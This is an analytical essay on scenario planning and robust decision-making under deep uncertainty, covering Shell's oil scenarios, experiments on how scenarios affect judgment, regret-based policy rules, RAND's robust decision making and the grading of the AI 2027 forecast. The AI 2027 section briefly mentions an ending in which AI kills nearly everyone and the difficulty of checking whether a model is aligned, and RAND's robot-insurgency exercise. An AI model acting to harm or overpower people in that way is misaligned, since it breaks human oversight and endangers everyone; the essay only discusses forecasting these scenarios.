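Companies and governments often make long-range plans using scenarios, which are a few contrasting stories about how the world might develop. They ask how their plans would fare in each one, without assigning probabilities to the future. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) report in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* that American and French government agencies began doing this in the 1950s. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US companies, said they used scenario planning.

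### How Shell did it

The best-known account of scenario planning is *Scenarios* (1985) by Pierre Wack, an economist who helped develop the method at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s.

Planners start with a decision. Shell, for example, had to decide whether to keep building refineries and ordering tankers as if demand for oil would keep rising smoothly. Planners then list the forces that could affect the result, such as economic growth, the policies of oil-producing countries and the price of other fuels.

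Next they separate what is already certain from what isn't. Wack's example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain can forecast a flood at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares about a week later.

The stories differ in how the remaining uncertainties turn out. In a standard method, planners choose two important uncertainties, give each two possible outcomes, and write a story for each of the four combinations. Shell's French company tried this in 1970, using the supply of natural gas (large or small) and the government's control of the oil market (liberalised or unchanged). Wack found the four scenarios of little help because they only restated uncertainties everybody knew about.

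Wack's team studied what each oil producer would want. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but couldn't usefully spend all the money from selling it, so it had a reason to leave oil in the ground. Indonesia needed the money but had much less oil. No country had both ample reserves and ample uses for the revenue. The team concluded that producers would hold back supply and that prices would rise sharply in the 1970s, whatever else happened.

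In September 1972, Pierre Wack and his fellow planners at Shell showed the company's top managers six scenarios. Three described a disruption of oil supply around 1975 and different responses to it. In the other three, oil stayed plentiful, and Wack used them mainly to show managers how much would have to go right for that to happen.

Finally, planners test their strategies against each scenario and watch for early signs of which one is coming. One of the scenarios with plentiful oil required about ten years of low economic growth, and Shell's planners dropped it when the world economy boomed. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came five or 15 years late, to see how much Shell would regret preparing for it too early. The oil embargo began in October 1973.

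### What would count as success?

Shell-style scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future", according to Harvard Business Review (2013). Wack wanted to change how managers saw the world, and he distrusted forecasts because they are usually right. They are built on the assumption that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail when people need them most. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

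Denying that scenarios are forecasts makes the method very hard to test. If one of the stories comes true, the planners can claim foresight, and if none does, they can say they weren't trying to predict anything.

But Wack did forecast the disruption. He wrote that "we knew it would happen", which amounts to a probability close to 100%. He was right about the event, though the 1972 scenarios were off by about two years on the date. That is impressive, but the success seems to have come from analysing what oil producers wanted. The same analysis could have supported a single forecast, so Shell's success is little evidence on whether writing several stories helped. The 1972 scenarios also changed less than Wack had hoped, since no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them.

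Phadnis and colleagues cite a study in which companies that used scenarios grew faster and were more profitable, but they point out that this may be because stronger companies are more likely to use scenarios.

### What the experiments measured

If the purpose of scenarios is to change minds, researchers can at least check whether they do. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested whether scenarios make people less overconfident. His subjects, MBA students, gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins and market shares after they had used scenarios.

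Wider ranges are better only if the original ones were too narrow. A student who changes "8% to 12%" to "5% to 15%" may be correcting an error or just becoming vaguer, and we can't tell which without knowing how often the truth falls inside the ranges. Schoemaker also had no control group. According to Phadnis and colleagues, a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek did have one and found the opposite. Psychology undergraduates who read one or more scenarios became more confident in their 50-year forecasts of quantities such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. The students in the two studies also differed in how well they knew the subject, so it isn't clear what explains the conflicting results.

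In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) studied framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a manager might approve a project when told it has an 80% chance of success but reject it when told it has a 20% chance of failure. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias, and it improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. The finding about framing is stronger, because the students rated the quality of their own decisions.

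Phadnis and colleagues ran the most realistic tests, in day-long workshops at three American transport agencies. Invited experts, including company owners and government planners, judged real investments in infrastructure such as highways and ports over the next 30 years. In the first two workshops, each expert gave recommendations before seeing any scenario, after a morning on one randomly assigned scenario, and again after an afternoon discussing all of them.

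At the second workshop, held at an ocean port, the scenarios led experts to change 69% of their 285 judgments between the first and last rounds. Their average confidence barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%. This pattern matches the results of neither earlier experiment.

Experts' judgments shifted towards the single scenario each had read that morning. When experts changed their minds about investments that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were favourable, compared with 47% of all changes. For investments that the group had found wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. If the judgments were independent, gaps this large would each arise by chance about one time in a hundred, although Phadnis and colleagues report less than one in a thousand. The result is slightly circular, because the experts had voted on which investments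 were useful shortly before they gave their new recommendations.

This shows that scenarios influence experts, but not clearly for the better. The port has only one future, yet an expert who had drawn a different scenario would probably have given different advice about it. The afternoon session is supposed to correct this by showing everyone all the scenarios. Experts who were completely certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgments, about half the rate of the others, so scenarios may have the least effect on the people who are most overconfident.

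At the third workshop, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible ways of investing in 13 types of infrastructure. After the experts had seen several scenarios, the share of answers favouring the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%. That seems a sensible reaction to uncertainty, but there was no control group, so any day spent discussing uncertainty may have had the same effect. The statistical tests also treat the 351 answers as independent, although each expert gave 13 of them.

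*Overcoming strategic persistence* reports an experiment with a business game that players could win only by changing strategy. Players who had imagined several scenarios were more willing to change. The researchers knew that the old strategy would stop working, but real managers don't know whether theirs will, so a method that encourages them to change strategy will sometimes make them abandon a good one.

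Scenarios also depend on who writes them and what the writers have just heard. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* reports that showing managers and students real but one-sided views of the business world could dramatically alter the scenarios they then wrote. A company that wants a wide range of futures may therefore get similar scenarios based on recent news.

### Why a detailed story is less likely than it feels

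One of Wack's scenarios with plentiful oil shows how quickly a story can become improbable. He called it the "three-miracles" scenario. The first miracle was that explorers would find enough oil in every one of the world's oil provinces. Shell's staff gave each province a 30% chance, which doesn't sound miraculous. But if there were five provinces and their chances were independent, the chance of success in all five would be

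0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0024,

or about one in 400. The chances probably weren't independent, since better drilling technology would help everywhere. In general,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

If success in one province raised the chance in each of the others to 60%, the chance of success in all five would be 0.3 × 0.6⁴, or about 3.9%. The other two miracles were that producers would willingly sell as much as consumers wanted, and that no war or accident would interrupt supply. If each of these had a generous 50% chance, the chance of all three miracles would be about 1%.

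Adding details to a story cannot make it more likely, but it tends to make the story feel more likely, because each event helps to explain the next. Psychologists call the mistake of judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts the conjunction fallacy. Schoemaker thought that scenarios use this bias to counteract overconfidence. A vivid story makes a neglected possibility seem more likely than it is, so people become less certain of the future they already expect.

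If the boxes in the four-box recipe cover every combination of two uncertainties, their probabilities add up to 100%, and each might have a probability of 25%. But the story written for a box is only one of the many things that could happen in it. If the story adds ten details, each 80% likely given everything before it, its probability is 0.25 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 2.7%. Four such stories would have a combined probability of about 11%, although a manager who reads them may feel that they cover nearly everything.

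In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock found evidence that Schoemaker's remedy can do harm. After experts had imagined various scenarios, they gave the alternatives probabilities that added up to more than one. The experts most at risk were usually the better forecasters, perhaps because people who take every scenario seriously give each one too much weight. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that Tetlock's "foxes", who changed their minds more readily in response to evidence, beat the more rigid "hedgehogs" on both calibration and discrimination. Yet in its summary of Tetlock's book, the investment research firm CXO Advisory lists probabilities that sum to more than one as the danger of open-mindedness.

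An expert might give a country a 60% chance of staying united and a 40% chance of splitting up. Then she imagines three ways it could stay united, which seem 25% likely each, and three ways it could split, which seem 20% likely each. These add up to 135%. Dividing each number by 1.35 brings the total back to 100%, but it raises the chance of a split from 40% to 44% without any new evidence. If she had imagined five ways to split, also at 20% each, rescaling to 100% would have given 57%, so her forecast now depends on how many scenarios she imagined.

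Teaching forecasters to check that their probabilities add up may help. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a forecasting tournament whose organisers gave participants less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario course taught them to consider the best and worst cases and to check that the probabilities of all the options added up to 100%. Collins considers the training a rare success in teaching people to overcome their biases. But because the scenario course taught both skills, its success wouldn't show that considering scenarios helped.

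### Ten thousand years in New Mexico

The planners of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant had to look much further ahead than Shell. The plant stores radioactive waste from nuclear weapons production deep in a bed of salt in New Mexico. Regulators wanted to know whether the waste would stay there for 10,000 years. Somebody could release it by accidentally drilling into it, so the answer depends on what people will be doing in New Mexico long after they may have forgotten the waste is there.

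In 1990, teams of experts described societies that might exist near the site over the next 10,000 years and estimated the probability that people would disturb it. The overall risk is the average of the risks under each society, weighted by how likely that society is. To use invented numbers, suppose a team gives a 70% chance to a society much like ours, with a 10% risk of disturbance, and a 30% chance to one that has lost the ability to drill deep holes, with a 1% risk. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 1% = 7.3%. But another team could imagine different societies, and nobody can check either team's forecast for thousands of years.

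The US government later adopted rules (40 CFR 194) that avoid most of this guesswork. Assessors must assume that society will stay as it is at the time of the application, and must base the rate of future drilling on drilling in the surrounding region over the previous 100 years. They still have to consider changes in geology, groundwater and climate, which scientists can say something about.

For instance, if companies had drilled 500 deep holes in an area of 1,000 square kilometres over the past century, the rate would be half a hole per square kilometre per century. Assessors would then assume 50 holes per square kilometre over 10,000 years. Anyone with the same drilling records would get the same figure, so critics can check it now. The applicants also can't make the site look safer by assuming that future societies won't drill.

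The result is no longer a forecast of what will happen, because hardly anybody expects people to drill for oil and gas at the same rate for 10,000 years. If they stopped after two centuries, there would be one hole per square kilometre instead of 50, so the rule would overstate the risk from drilling. But if people started using the salt beds for something nobody does today, the rule could badly understate the risk, and nobody could predict that from a drilling record. The experts could at least include such possibilities in their stories.

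Even data about the past can leave the current rate uncertain. If half of those 500 holes dated from the last 20 years, the current rate would be two and a half times the average for the century.

This seems a reasonable compromise for a regulator who has to approve or reject a site and defend the decision in court. It wouldn't work for a singularity, because assuming that present conditions will continue rules one out.

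### AI scenarios with dates

Some scenarios about AI are much easier to grade than Shell's. In 2021, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes year by year how he expected AI to develop. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) says "He got it all right" but notes some exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The rise in AI propaganda he expected didn't happen.

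This favourable verdict comes from a collaborator, since Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, helped Kokotajlo with his next scenario. Alexander also doesn't say how many of the forecasts were easy, a weakness shared by other grades given to futurists. Still, in two of the three errors Kokotajlo expected things to happen later than they did, so he wasn't simply exaggerating the speed of progress.

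Kokotajlo had meant to continue the story up to artificial general intelligence, but stopped at 2026. In April 2025 he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, which goes further. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that they saw no good scenarios that tried to "play all the way through". In their story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming, and AI advances from there to superintelligence during 2027.

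The AI Futures Project published its first grades in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The table shows some of the predictions.

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date when the leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
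| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

For each numerical prediction, the authors estimated how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they are taking twice as long. The overall pace was about 65%.

That figure depends on how the predictions are combined. The authors averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. They rejected this because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less important. That is a fair reason, but the choice of method affects the figure about as much as any event in 2025 did.

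In one case, forecasters published a graph that contained an error. It showed the predicted length of programming tasks that AI systems could complete 80% of the time. Actual progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but 104% of the pace in a typical run of their model. The published graph should be the one scored, since readers saw it, but the typical run may be better evidence of whether the model is good.

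They had also misjudged how much AI was already speeding up AI research, and their prediction about this speed-up received one of the lowest grades. In a reply to readers, AI Futures Project explained that the authors had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, so their revised estimate for the end of that year was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025. A reply published by Second Thoughts likewise attributes the low grade mostly to this initial overestimate rather than to slow progress since then.

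*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's check in autumn 2025, put progress only about one month behind the scenario. A one-month delay six months after publication is a pace of about 83%. A pace of 65% over the nine months to the end of 2025 would mean a delay of about three months. The two estimates therefore differ, but by less than "one month behind" and "65%" suggest.

In August 2026 the authors raised their estimate to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as their main figure. Part of the increase came not from faster progress but from AI Futures Project dropping some old predictions from the calculation, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, where the story had been much too optimistic. The authors thought their chapter on early 2026 had been very accurate but considered the one on mid-2026 "more of a miss". They saw no sign that the Chinese government was bringing the country's AI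 projects together and giving priority to acquiring computing power, as it does in the story. Their biggest error was about how much public attention AI would receive.

### What the grades leave out

Every prediction graded so far concerns the period before the transformation. The first grades covered events up to the end of 2025 and the second up to mid-2026, but the scenario's transition to superintelligence happens in 2027.

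The AI Futures Project used the grades to adjust the scenario's date for the transition. In the story, the transition runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The project then moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. At 75%, it expected AI to take over programming in mid-2027. Its update of 10 November is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (AI Futures Project, 2026).

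This adjustment assumes that the rest of the story will happen in the same order, only more slowly. The grades can't be used to test that assumption, because people who disagree about later events may have expected the same things of 2025 and 2026. One may think superintelligence will follow within a year of automated programming, while another thinks a shortage of computing power will delay it for 20 years. The authors expected that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the transition would begin in 2027.

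The scenario also differs slightly from its authors' forecasts. They chose 2027 because it seemed the most likely single year, but an event can have only a 20% chance of happening in its most likely year. Lifland's median date for AI that could outperform human programmers was 2030. If such AI does arrive in 2030, *AI 2027* will look three years too early even though Lifland's own forecast was excellent.

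The parts of *AI 2027* that worry people most may be the hardest to grade. One reader commented on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that we can't grade a claim that a model was aligned, meaning that it had the goals its developers intended, until something goes badly wrong. The assessment itself says that the scenario's description of how companies train models to behave had held up, but admits that this description was already true when *AI 2027* was published. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills nearly everyone, so there may be nobody left to grade that ending if it comes true.

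## Choosing policies without trusted probabilities

Governments have to make decisions about the distant future even when nobody can grade the forecasts in time. Some analysts therefore evaluate policies instead of forecasts. They work out how each policy would perform in many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably well in nearly all of them, without claiming to know how likely each future is. Scenario planners do something similar with a few stories, but a computer model can produce thousands of futures and calculate the results in each.

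These methods are for deep uncertainty, when people do not know or cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.

### Regret and the missing future

Suppose a government has three policies to choose from and can think of three futures. The table shows each policy's payoff in each future, with its regret in brackets. Regret is the gap between a policy's payoff and the highest payoff any of the three policies has in that future.

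| Policy | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (0) | 2 (3) | −20 (21) | −20 | 21 |
| B | 6 (4) | 5 (0) | −2 (3) | −2 | 4 |
| C | 1 (9) | 1 (4) | 1 (0) | 1 | 9 |

Without using probabilities, a cautious government might choose the policy with the best worst case, which is C because it scores at least 1 in every future. Another rule that needs no probabilities, minimax regret, chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score available in that future. This rule selects B, whose regret is never more than 4 points, while C's is 9 points in future 1.

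Adding a fourth future, in which A and C yield 0 and B yields −40, raises B's largest regret to 40, so minimax regret switches to C. A government that hadn't thought of this future would have chosen B, and it couldn't have learned from the table that a future was missing.

C is still the best option under the best-worst-case rule, but only because B happens to do badly in the new future. If we add a fifth future in which C yields −50 and the others yield 0, A becomes the best option under both rules, although it ranked last under both when there were three futures.

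Adding every future anyone can imagine may also lead to a bad choice, because neither rule depends on how likely each future is. Suppose futures 1 to 3 are equally likely and future 4 has probability p. B's expected payoff is 3(1 − p) − 40p and C's is 1 − p, so B is better on average if p is below 1/21, about 4.8%, but C would still be the minimax-regret choice even if p were one in a billion.

Adding a policy that minimax regret rejects can also change which policy it chooses. Suppose policy D is added in the original three futures, with payoffs of −10, −10 and 10. D's largest regret is 20, so the rule rejects it. But D's payoff in future 3 raises B's largest regret to 12, so the rule now prefers C to B.

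Minimax regret comes from Leonard Savage, the statistician who proposed the "something else" category. Lempert, Popper and Bankes explain in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) that Savage recommended it for people who are vague about the probabilities but certain that some policy would keep even the largest loss acceptably small. That condition fails if every available policy could end in human extinction. The rule is still sensible in one respect, because a future in which humanity dies out whatever the government does gives every policy zero regret and so doesn't affect the choice.

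### Searching for failures

Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed robust decision making, a method that tries to find futures analysts have missed. Analysts pick a promising policy and run a model with thousands of different assumptions to find futures in which the policy fails. They then revise the policy and search again.

Their example was how the world could keep growing richer during the twenty-first century without ruining the environment. They adapted a simple model called Wonderland, which has 43 inputs. It divides the world into a rich North and a poorer South and tracks output per person, population and the environment's ability to absorb pollution. The policies make pollution per unit of output fall faster, at a cost. If environmental damage appears later, future leaders respond in their own way.

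Because people disagree about what makes a good future, Lempert and colleagues used four measures. All include income and lifespan, but some cover only the North and some also include the environment. The scores are yearly rates of improvement. The twentieth century scores 2.1% on one measure, and the 1930s and 1940s score less than 1%. A regret of one percentage point is therefore roughly the difference between a century like the twentieth and a century like those two decades.

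The researchers first tested 16 fixed policies, each of which failed badly in at least one future. One of them, Slight Speed-Up, makes pollution per unit of output fall one percentage point a year faster in both regions. It did well in three futures based on published scenarios, including one of social collapse called "Barbarization", so a planner who considered only those three might have chosen it. But when the researchers varied economic growth and the rate at which pollution fell, Slight Speed-Up failed badly in many futures, some of them only slightly different from Barbarization. More drastic policies wasted money in futures where the problem would mostly have gone away without them.

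The researchers then tried policies that adjust over time. One, called No Increase, required pollution per unit of output to fall as fast as the economy grew. It looked good until a computer search found a future in which cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as it had in the past. Meeting the target in that future destroyed the South's economy. The policy scored −7%, while the best alternative scored 6%.

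So they next tried Safety Valve, which kept the same target but relaxed it if the cost exceeded 1% of GDP. The search found a future in which this policy failed too. In that future, pollution caused waves of epidemics in the South, and later leaders there cared nothing about health. Safety Valve scored −10%, though even the best alternative scored −2%.

Instead of revising the policy again, Lempert and colleagues asked how likely such failures would have to be before a government should choose something else. Safety Valve had a regret of more than two percentage points in 51 of 2,278 futures. The policy that did best in those 51 would be the better choice overall only if each of them were nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. Their combined probability would then be about

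(10 × 51) / (10 × 51 + 2,227) ≈ 19%,

compared with 2% if all the futures were equally likely.

This is the same kind of calculation as the 4.8% threshold for policy B. It doesn't estimate how likely the failures are, but it replaces dozens of hard questions with one. If the model is accurate, a minister who is sure that the failures' combined probability is below 19% can choose Safety Valve without deciding whether it is 1% or 10%.

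### Surprises somebody has to think of

Lempert and colleagues also asked RAND experts to suggest surprises that might make Safety Valve fail. The experts suggested a technological breakthrough that makes pollution fall twice as fast from 2030, an epidemic that doubles death rates between 2030 and 2050, and a future in which people live in virtual worlds and care about nothing familiar to us.

None of these made much difference. The breakthrough had the largest measured effect. Safety Valve then failed in 61 of 2,264 futures, and a government should abandon it if each of those 61 were about five times as likely as each of the others, which would make them about 12% likely in total. The researchers admitted that the experts would undoubtedly have found more damaging surprises with more time or a more flexible model.

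The virtual worlds come closest to a singularity, and they show how hard one is to model. The researchers represented them by changing the preferences of future leaders from 2030, but still judged the results by income, lifespan and the environment. Those measures might mean little to people living in worlds they had created.

A model also can't produce a future that its equations rule out. Lempert and colleagues considered using International Futures, a far more detailed model covering 162 countries. That model is built on the assumption that markets will keep working throughout the century, so no policy can lead to the kind of collapse called Barbarization, and every policy would look safe from it even after a million runs.

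They therefore think the main danger of their method is considering too narrow a range of futures, and they advise analysts to include futures that may turn out to be impossible. Including such futures is safer in robust decision making than under minimax regret, because people can still dismiss a far-fetched failure at the end.

We might hope that a policy that survives thousands of known futures is also more likely to survive an unknown one. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) mention this argument in *Tough enough?* but aren't sure they endorse it. The argument seems reasonable when the unknown future has the same kinds of problems as the known ones, such as an unusually expensive disaster, but much weaker if that future works differently.

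### Acting, watching and switching

Safety Valve did better than the fixed policies partly because it responds to events. Planners who use adaptive pathways extend this approach by choosing a first step, later steps that would still be possible after it, and signposts, which are observations they use to decide when to switch.

Suppose a coastal town has a wall that will work until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and a bigger barrier would take 20 years to build. The town should start building when the sea reaches

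signpost = limit − speed of change × time needed to respond.

If the sea is rising by one centimetre a year, the signpost is 50 − 1 × 20 = 30 centimetres. The town has to know how fast the sea could rise during the 20 years of construction, but it doesn't have to forecast the sea level in 2100. If the rise speeds up to four centimetres a year just after the town passes the signpost, the water will reach the limit in five years, 15 years before the barrier is ready.

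Accelerating change makes it much harder to respond in time. If a danger doubles every year and a government needs five years to respond, it has to start by the time the danger reaches 1/32, about 3%, of the level it can't tolerate. At that point the danger may be too small to notice. A signpost based on economic growth, for example, would give no useful warning of Hanson's new growth mode.

In LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that governments should start building the capacity to regulate transformative AI now, before they know what they will need, because building it takes a long time and they may run out of time if they wait for the uncertainty to resolve. Having that capacity in place shortens the response time in the formula, so a later signpost can still give enough warning.

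Switching also requires people who can notice the signpost and act on it. In the worst futures that Lempert and colleagues found for both No Increase and Safety Valve, future leaders were bad at detecting environmental damage. After a singularity, humans might no longer be able to switch policies.

### How wrong can the best guess be?

In info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, the analyst starts with a best guess and a result that would be good enough. For each policy, the analyst then works out how far the truth could be from the guess, in any direction, before the policy might fail to deliver that result. The best policy is the one that tolerates the largest error.

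Suppose a government's best guess for economic growth is 3% a year. One pension policy gives acceptable results if growth is between 1% and 5%, and another does if growth is between 2.5% and 30%. The first policy tolerates an error of two percentage points and the second only half a point, so the first is the better choice under info-gap theory. But the second works over a far wider range, including explosive growth.

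The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised the theory for this reason. The theory's test searches outwards from the guess and stops at the first failure, so it ignores how a policy performs beyond that point. If the best guess were 10%, the second policy would tolerate an error of 7.5 points and the first would already have failed. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on the guess, which may be very poor when uncertainty is severe.

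Caring most about small errors makes sense if the guess is roughly right, which a defender can say of next year's growth but not of growth after a singularity. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) describe a broader version of the idea, which they call robust satisficing. They recommend the option that gives a good enough result "under the widest set of circumstances". Taken literally, that would favour the second pension policy.

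### Is the list of futures a hidden forecast?

A Bayesian might object that this approach still relies on probabilities. Analysts who call a policy robust because it works in 98% of the futures on their list seem to be treating those futures as equally likely, and leaving a future out in effect gives it a probability of zero. On this view, choosing the futures amounts to choosing a prior (a set of starting probabilities) without acknowledging or defending it.

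In the RAND study, Safety Valve failed in 2% of the sampled futures. If the researchers had sampled ten times as many futures from the region where it fails, it would have failed in 19% (510 of 2,737), even though the policy and the world were the same. They also discarded futures whose population assumptions gave the South fewer than 7 billion or more than 15 billion people in 2050. They had reasons, but excluding those futures was a judgment about probability.

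Mogensen and Thorstad take the objection seriously but suggest it may be answerable. Part of the answer is that some methods don't count futures. Under minimax regret, listing the same future ten times changes nothing, because only the largest regret matters. Robust decision making can also report thresholds, such as the 19% threshold for abandoning Safety Valve. That threshold would have stayed about the same if the researchers had sampled the failures more heavily, because it depends on each policy's average loss in each of the two groups of futures. The calculation still involves some judgment, since it treats the futures within each group as equally likely.

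Analysts can also show how their advice changes with the probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax combined with subsidies for new technology. The researchers mapped which policy was better for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of the economy breaking some standard assumptions. The combination was better when both probabilities were moderate or high. People who disagree about the exact probabilities may therefore still favor the same policy.

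This answers the objection about how much weight each future gets, but not the one about futures missing from the list. Bayesians have the same problem with their catch-all hypothesis. If the list is published, critics can at least add a future and rerun the analysis.

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why we should settle for policies that are good enough. They suggest a comparison with approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Each future can "vote" for every policy that gives a good enough result in it. In the original table, if a payoff of 1 is good enough, C wins with three votes. If the standard is 5, B wins with two and C gets none. Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as acceptable before the analysis can identify a robust policy, and that is a value judgment that forecasts can't settle.

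### AI policy

Published AI policy proposals mostly apply this reasoning without a computer search. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course artificial general intelligence takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. This is a robustness argument, but to test a particular measure we would need to know in which futures it fails.

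*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends early action that governments can scale up, rules that respond quickly to changing conditions, and risk thresholds suited to complex systems. It quotes the European Union's AI Act, which defines systemic risk as "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", a definition that excludes unforeseeable harms until they happen.

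*Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that in finance and public health, people know from history or theory at least some of what can go wrong. For the most advanced AI, the list of possible outcomes is itself uncertain, so insurers and regulators can't start by assigning probabilities to a complete list.

RAND has also run exercises based on a single future. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one about a robot insurgency. Participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan prepared in advance. Analysts could test these measures against other futures. Resilient infrastructure would probably help in many of them, while a response plan written for a robot insurgency might be useless in a financial crisis caused by AI.

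Drescher (2026), in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, proposes using computer models to search for robust and adaptive AI policies. She writes that she hasn't seen anyone do this, though this is her impression and she didn't review the literature systematically. The hardest part may be building a model that people who disagree about AI all accept as a fair test. A model in which AI can't speed up AI research would have the same defect as the one in which markets never fail.

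### Do these methods lead to better decisions?

The 2003 study can't answer this question because it was a demonstration. Lempert and colleagues made no recommendations about sustainable development, and their own colleagues played the stakeholders. The study is good evidence that a computer search can find weaknesses that a few scenarios miss, but those weaknesses were in a simplified model.

Regret would be hard to measure from real decisions because it depends on what the rejected policies would have achieved, which nobody observes. If a government chooses a cautious policy and no disaster follows, the caution may have prevented one or wasted money.

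Some of the claimed benefits are easier to check. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that such methods can repair the broken conversation between experts, decision makers and the public. Researchers could randomly assign groups of people who disagree about AI to robust decision making or to an ordinary discussion of forecasts, then compare how often the groups agree on a policy. Agreement would matter to a government that can't act without it, though it wouldn't make the policy a good one.

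Researchers could test the quality of the decisions in simulated worlds. Some teams would choose policies using a best forecast and others using robust decision making, all with the same information and time. Halfway through some simulations, the rules would change in a way that no team had been told was possible. The researchers could then replay each world with every policy and calculate the regret exactly. If the robust policies did better only when the rules stayed the same, that would be a strong reason not to rely on them for a singularity.
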